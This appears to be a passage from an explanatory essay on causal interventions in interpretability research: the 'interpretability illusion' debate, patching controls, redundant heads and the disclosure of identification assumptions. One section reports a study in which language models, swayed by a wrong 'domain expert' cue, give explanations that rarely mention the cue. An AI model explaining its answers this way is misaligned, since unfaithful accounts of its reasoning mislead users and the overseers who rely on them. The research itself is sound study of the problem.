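Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, make this point in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They interpret a rate of about 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also distrust the share of logit difference removed as a measure, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent would count as removing half the difference.

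That example is less damaging than it looks, because the swap lowered the odds of the right name, though not enough to change the answer. GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7 per cent of that difference would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1.

Makelov and colleagues also report the illusion in factual recall, where they learned directions that changed the model's answer from one fact's object to another's. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so success shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues would train a direction on many facts and test it on new ones.

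Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that a good direction can fail the test for illusions. In the version of the network that outputs *c* + 2*b*, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out *c*, the number the network really uses. Its ignored part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 along the effective part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction appears to lose most of its effect.

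This result depends on leaving the effective part at its original length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, but they suggest that this makes the problem worse, whereas the arithmetic shows that rescaling removes the problem. However, rescaling also lets the misleading direction pass the test, because this network has only one output number and every direction that affects it has the same effective part. The small network therefore can't be used to check whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP layer has up to 768 effective dimensions, so different directions can have different effective parts there.

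The deeper disagreement is about whether the dormant route counts as unused. We can also describe the first network's score as

*c* + 3*b* = 1.5*x* − 1.5*x* + *x*

where the term 1.5*x* comes from the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and −1.5*x* from the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. On this description, the network uses *x* three times and two of the contributions always cancel. The swap changes one of them and upsets the balance. Both descriptions are correct, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between them is artificial in so small a network. In a transformer, they argue, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a cancelling pair, which they find implausible. Wu and colleagues would call a well-supported case a discovery about how the network distributes information, and reject the word "illusion".

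Neither side disputes the geometry, and both found the name's position in the residual stream at layer 8, with success rates of 70 to 75 per cent. So the example shows that getting the predicted output is not enough to conclude that the model normally uses this direction, much as successful steering does not show how a model becomes sycophantic. But these experiments don't establish how often a direction works on new prompts even though the model doesn't use it.

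The dormant route may also explain why ROME edits succeed at layers where causal tracing shows little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of small change ROME makes to the layer's weights. An edit could therefore work by opening a new route, whether or not the layer had stored the fact.

### States that never arise naturally

The state (0, 1, −1) cannot occur in an ordinary run of the three-number network, because *a* always equals *c* and *b* is always 0. Random noise can also produce states like this, and even swaps with meaningful values can.

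*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares patched and natural activations for three common methods: patching along the average difference between two groups of activations, editing with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. It measures the gap with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match those in another. Patched activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Even patches along a single average direction, which often change behaviour as expected, produced unnatural states.

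A harmless swap can produce a state farther from the natural ones than a misleading swap does. The natural states of the three-number network are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). The misleading swap produces (0, 1, −1) or (0, −1, 1), each about 1.4 from the nearest natural state. Exchanging *c*, the number that the network uses, produces (−1, 0, 1) or (1, 0, −1), each 2 away. This second swap is harmless because its only unnatural feature is a mismatch between *a* and *c*, and nothing later in the network uses *a*. Whether a swap misleads depends on whether later layers respond to the unnatural part of the state, which the distance doesn't measure.

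Researchers can still avoid some needless divergence. Sparse autoencoders are a clear case because they never reproduce an activation exactly. Suppose *h* is the original activation, *z* its list of feature strengths, *D* the matrix that turns strengths back into an activation, and *z′* the edited strengths. Replacing *h* with the autoencoder's output for *z′* changes the chosen feature and also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that adds only the intended change:

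*h′* = *h* + *D*(*z′* − *z*)

If *z′* = *z*, the edit returns the original activation. A researcher can test any method with this kind of "null edit" by running the whole procedure without changing the variable. If the output still changes, the procedure itself is disrupting the model's computation.

The formula still allows combinations of features that never occur together. Taking the new value from a real run, without rescaling it, reduces this risk further.

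### Would a scrambled version work as well?

Intervening along a direction can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the variable the direction is supposed to represent. Testing for this requires an identity-matched control, which is an intervention built by the same procedure but with the variable's identity scrambled.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) built several such controls in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what produced the answer or is made up afterwards. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The cue raised the rate of answering X by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. When asked why they had chosen X, the models attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.8, 0.4 and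 6.4 per cent of explanations respectively.

An explanation can depend on the cue without mentioning it, so the transcripts can't settle the question. Eftekharizadeh therefore compared explanation runs whose cue named X with identical runs whose cue named a different wrong option. The answer that the model had to explain was X in both. Three kinds of internal evidence looked promising until their controls came in:

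| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Promising result | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They had 2.4 times the effect of random components of the same kind and layer | Repeat the comparison on separate questions | The ratio was 1.85, below the required 2 |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | The model's next-word probabilities moved by 0.194, where 1 is the effect of changing the cue | Copy from a run with a different cue | They moved by 0.189 |
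| A direction encodes which option the cue named | It explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between cues on new questions | Fit a direction to scrambled labels | It reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the strongest effect |

The search for important components could find a strong effect. On the answering run, with a different kind of cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's influence. On the explanation run, the effect was too weak to distinguish from that of components that matter for producing any text.

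The copying experiment is the closest of the three to an ordinary swap. Most of its apparent effect came from a misalignment that placed activations from the cue's words on the question's words. Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length. The part of the effect that depended on which cue the source contained was then −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). A source whose cue named an option that did not exist had a general effect ten times as large as the real one. We could not have learned anything about the cue just by seeing the output change after a patch.

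For the third test, Eftekharizadeh treated each activation at the end of the question as the sum of a part for the question and a part for the option named by the cue. Subtracting the activations from two runs of the same question removes the question's part, and combining many such differences gives a direction from any option to any other. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where this direction predicted best on held-out questions, so the choice did not depend on the intervention's effect.

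One intervention erased the activation's component along the direction, and the other replaced it with the value from the run with the other cue. The two controls were a random direction that matched the general spread of the activations and a direction fitted in the same way after randomly relabelling the options for each training question.

Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest effect, but it moved the model's next-word probabilities only 0.28 per cent as far as changing the cue did. The effect clearly exceeded that of the random direction in all three repetitions, so a researcher with only that control would have reported a success. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result therefore failed the test fixed beforehand, which required the upper confidence limit on this share to be below 50 per cent. Exchanging the component had no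 detectable effect in this model.

The scrambled control may be too strict. Relabelling changes the option each difference is attributed to, but the differences still come from real changes of cue. A weighted sum of them probably points into the part of the activation space that encodes the options, so erasing it could remove information about the cue. If so, a model that did use the cue could fail the test. Eftekharizadeh reports that scrambling also produced three to four times as many distinct pairs of options, and presents the control as a stress test that does not isolate the cue's identity.

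### How large was each edit?

Edits along two directions of length 1 can differ greatly in size. If an activation is (3, 0.5), erasing the first coordinate removes 3 and erasing the second removes 0.5. The larger edit may have a larger effect regardless of what the coordinates represent.

Eftekharizadeh measured the size of every edit to check whether it could explain the results. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the scrambled direction made edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing the cue direction, so edit size does not explain why that control did so well. Erasing the random direction made edits about 1.9 times as large. In exchanges, however, the controls' edits were less than half as large as the cue direction's in every model, which biases the comparison in favour of the tested hypothesis.

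The imbalance matters most for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which passed the test. Exchanging its cue component moved the output by 0.00047 on the same scale (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), and both controls had much smaller effects in all three repetitions. But the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random direction.

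The scrambled direction reproduced 16 to 23 per cent of the effect with 36 to 39 per cent of the edit size. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would raise its share to between 40 and 65 per cent, which could be below or above the 50 per cent limit. This correction is rough, and Eftekharizadeh deliberately did not rescale anything after seeing the results. The result still counts as a pass, and the audit is reported with it.

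The test may have passed for another reason. Changing the cue from X to another option also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. The direction could encode this agreement instead of the option's identity, and the design can't distinguish between the two.

For the three models that failed, we can conclude only that the causal claim is not established. Each was tested with one kind of intervention at one site and strength, so its explanation could still depend on the cue through other sites or a non-linear code. Passing is necessary to establish the claim, but not sufficient.

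The study also shows why a confidence interval cannot replace these controls. In Qwen3-8B, exchanging the cue component had a statistically significant effect, but it was about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had a significant effect on the questions used for design decisions but not on the test questions. This evidence comes from one single-author preprint, which used small models and an artificial cue.

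A researcher can use the same control when swapping France for China. They would fit a direction after shuffling the country labels across prompts, scale its edits to match the size of the real swap's edits, and count how often "Beijing" appears. Because the prediction is a particular word, it would be much harder for a scrambled direction to match a high success rate than it was to match a slight shift in probabilities.

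### Causes that single swaps miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers rely on a counterfactual theory of causation with two known weaknesses. One is overdetermination, the problem that redundant heads pose for ablation. A researcher who tests each cause separately, whether by ablation or by single swaps, may miss them all.

Suppose two heads each carry a country and add 3 to the logit of its capital, and another part of the model adds 1 to "Paris". In a question about France, "Paris" has a logit of 7. Swapping China into one head gives "Paris" 4 and "Beijing" 3, so the answer stays the same. Swapping China into both gives "Paris" 1 and "Beijing" 6, so the answer changes. Testing one head at a time would therefore miss that the two heads together control the answer.

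Wu and colleagues found something similar in the name-completion task. A learned direction in the combined output of layer 8's attention heads transferred the name's position with about 48 per cent success. Directions learned in each head separately had 0 per cent success, and the two most important heads together had less than 20 per cent. Testing one head at a time would have suggested that this layer's attention had no role.

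For the same reason, a successful swap at one site doesn't show that the model needs that site. Swapping or removing several sites together can reveal redundant sites and backup components, but the number of combinations grows quickly (ten candidate heads form 45 pairs).

Mueller's other concern is that counterfactual dependence is not generally transitive, so *A* can affect *B* and *B* can affect *C* without *A* affecting *C*. Suppose a model identifies the family of the language spoken in France by finding the country, then the language, then the family. Swapping France for Spain changes the language from French to Spanish. Separately, swapping French for Mandarin changes the family from Romance to Sinitic. Each step depends on the one before it, but swapping France for Spain leaves the answer at "Romance" because French and Spanish are both Romance languages.

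Researchers who build a circuit diagram by testing one link at a time can draw a path along which a particular change never reaches the output. They also need to test the whole path, using pairs of values for which the causal model predicts different final answers.

### When the mapping does the work

Most researchers use a linear mapping between activations and variables, such as a direction for the country, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any kind. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if any mapping is allowed, every neural network can be mapped to every algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. The definition then rules out no algorithm.

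Two-digit addition gives an idea of how this could happen. Suppose a site holds enough information to identify both numbers in 17 + 25, and that the network has no variable for carrying a one. A sufficiently flexible mapping could do the following:

1. Identify the two numbers from the activation.
2. Calculate for itself that the carry is 1.
3. When the researcher sets the carry to 0, find an activation that makes the network answer 32, such as the one for 20 + 12.
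4. Write that activation into the site.

The network outputs "32", as the hypothesis predicts, but the mapping did the arithmetic and the network only computed a different sum. A powerful probe can similarly learn a task itself. Intervening does not solve the problem here, because the swaps succeed even when the mapping does the arithmetic.

Success on new sums may still mislead, since a flexible mapping could learn a rule that holds for all of them. The same doubt applies to the higher country score that a team got by adding non-linear functions to DAS.

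Limiting the mapping to straight directions makes success more informative, because a linear mapping can do much less of the calculation. But this limit assumes that networks store information linearly, and where that is false, the researcher will miss real variables. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the linear restriction, they see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Even a linear mapping can produce a misleading swap, as it did in the three-number network.

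Researchers can at least choose the class of mapping before seeing results and fit the same class to a network with random weights. If a mapping can make the untrained network follow the algorithm equally well, success on the trained network is weak evidence of what it has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite such a comparison for sparse autoencoders. In several settings, standard interpretability scores were similar whether the underlying language model had random or trained weights.

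### Stating the assumptions

Each of these problems breaks an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the causal conclusion to follow from the experiment. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers usually leave such conditions unstated. The three-number network violates one of their example assumptions for activation patching, "pathway exclusivity", which is that a patch does not open a dormant parallel route.

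Lin and Liu examined ten prominent papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed the assumptions in part. None ran a test that could have falsified an assumption, though three partly analyzed how sensitive their results were. Five papers used a score, such as the faithfulness of a circuit, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so they do not present these figures as estimates for the field.

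Two larger audits provide weaker evidence than their size suggests. In one, two people coded 30 papers and found that between 19 and 26 gave a score instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. In the other, one of the paper's authors coded 20 of the same 30 papers and found 16 that did so. Neither audit found a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, which would not include one. The first audit's two coders also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict about whether papers disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

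The argument for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu borrow it from econometrics, where authors routinely name the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that critics can attack them directly. They want authors of papers on neural networks to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
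4. give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible finding that would count against each core assumption;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For the France-to-China swap, an author might state that the swap activates no dormant route, and test this by swapping the disconnected and dormant parts of the direction separately. If neither part worked alone, the author could claim only that "this direction can control the capital that the model names", not that "the model uses this direction to find the capital". Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

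The table lists controls for the main rival explanations of a successful swap, including the copied answer discussed earlier.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The swap copied the source's finished answer | Use a source prompt that asks a different question | The source prompt's own answer appears |
| The swap opened a dormant route | Exchange the disconnected part, the dormant part and the whole component separately | The effect appears only when the two parts move together |
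| Almost any foreign activation would have the same effect | Copy from a source with a different value, and from a neutral source of the same length | The output moves just as far |
| The fitting procedure creates the effect | Fit a direction to scrambled labels | The scrambled direction reproduces much of the effect |
| The tested edit was larger than the control's | Measure both edits and make them equal | The difference between their effects disappears |
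| The model is reacting to an unnatural state | Run a null edit, and repeat the swap with values from real runs | The null edit changes the output, or the effect vanishes with natural values |
| Other sites carry the same variable, so this one may not be necessary | Swap and remove sites separately and together | The answer survives the loss of this site but not the loss of several |
| The mapping computes the variable itself | Fix a simple class of mapping in advance, and fit the same class to a network with random weights | The random network follows the algorithm about as well |
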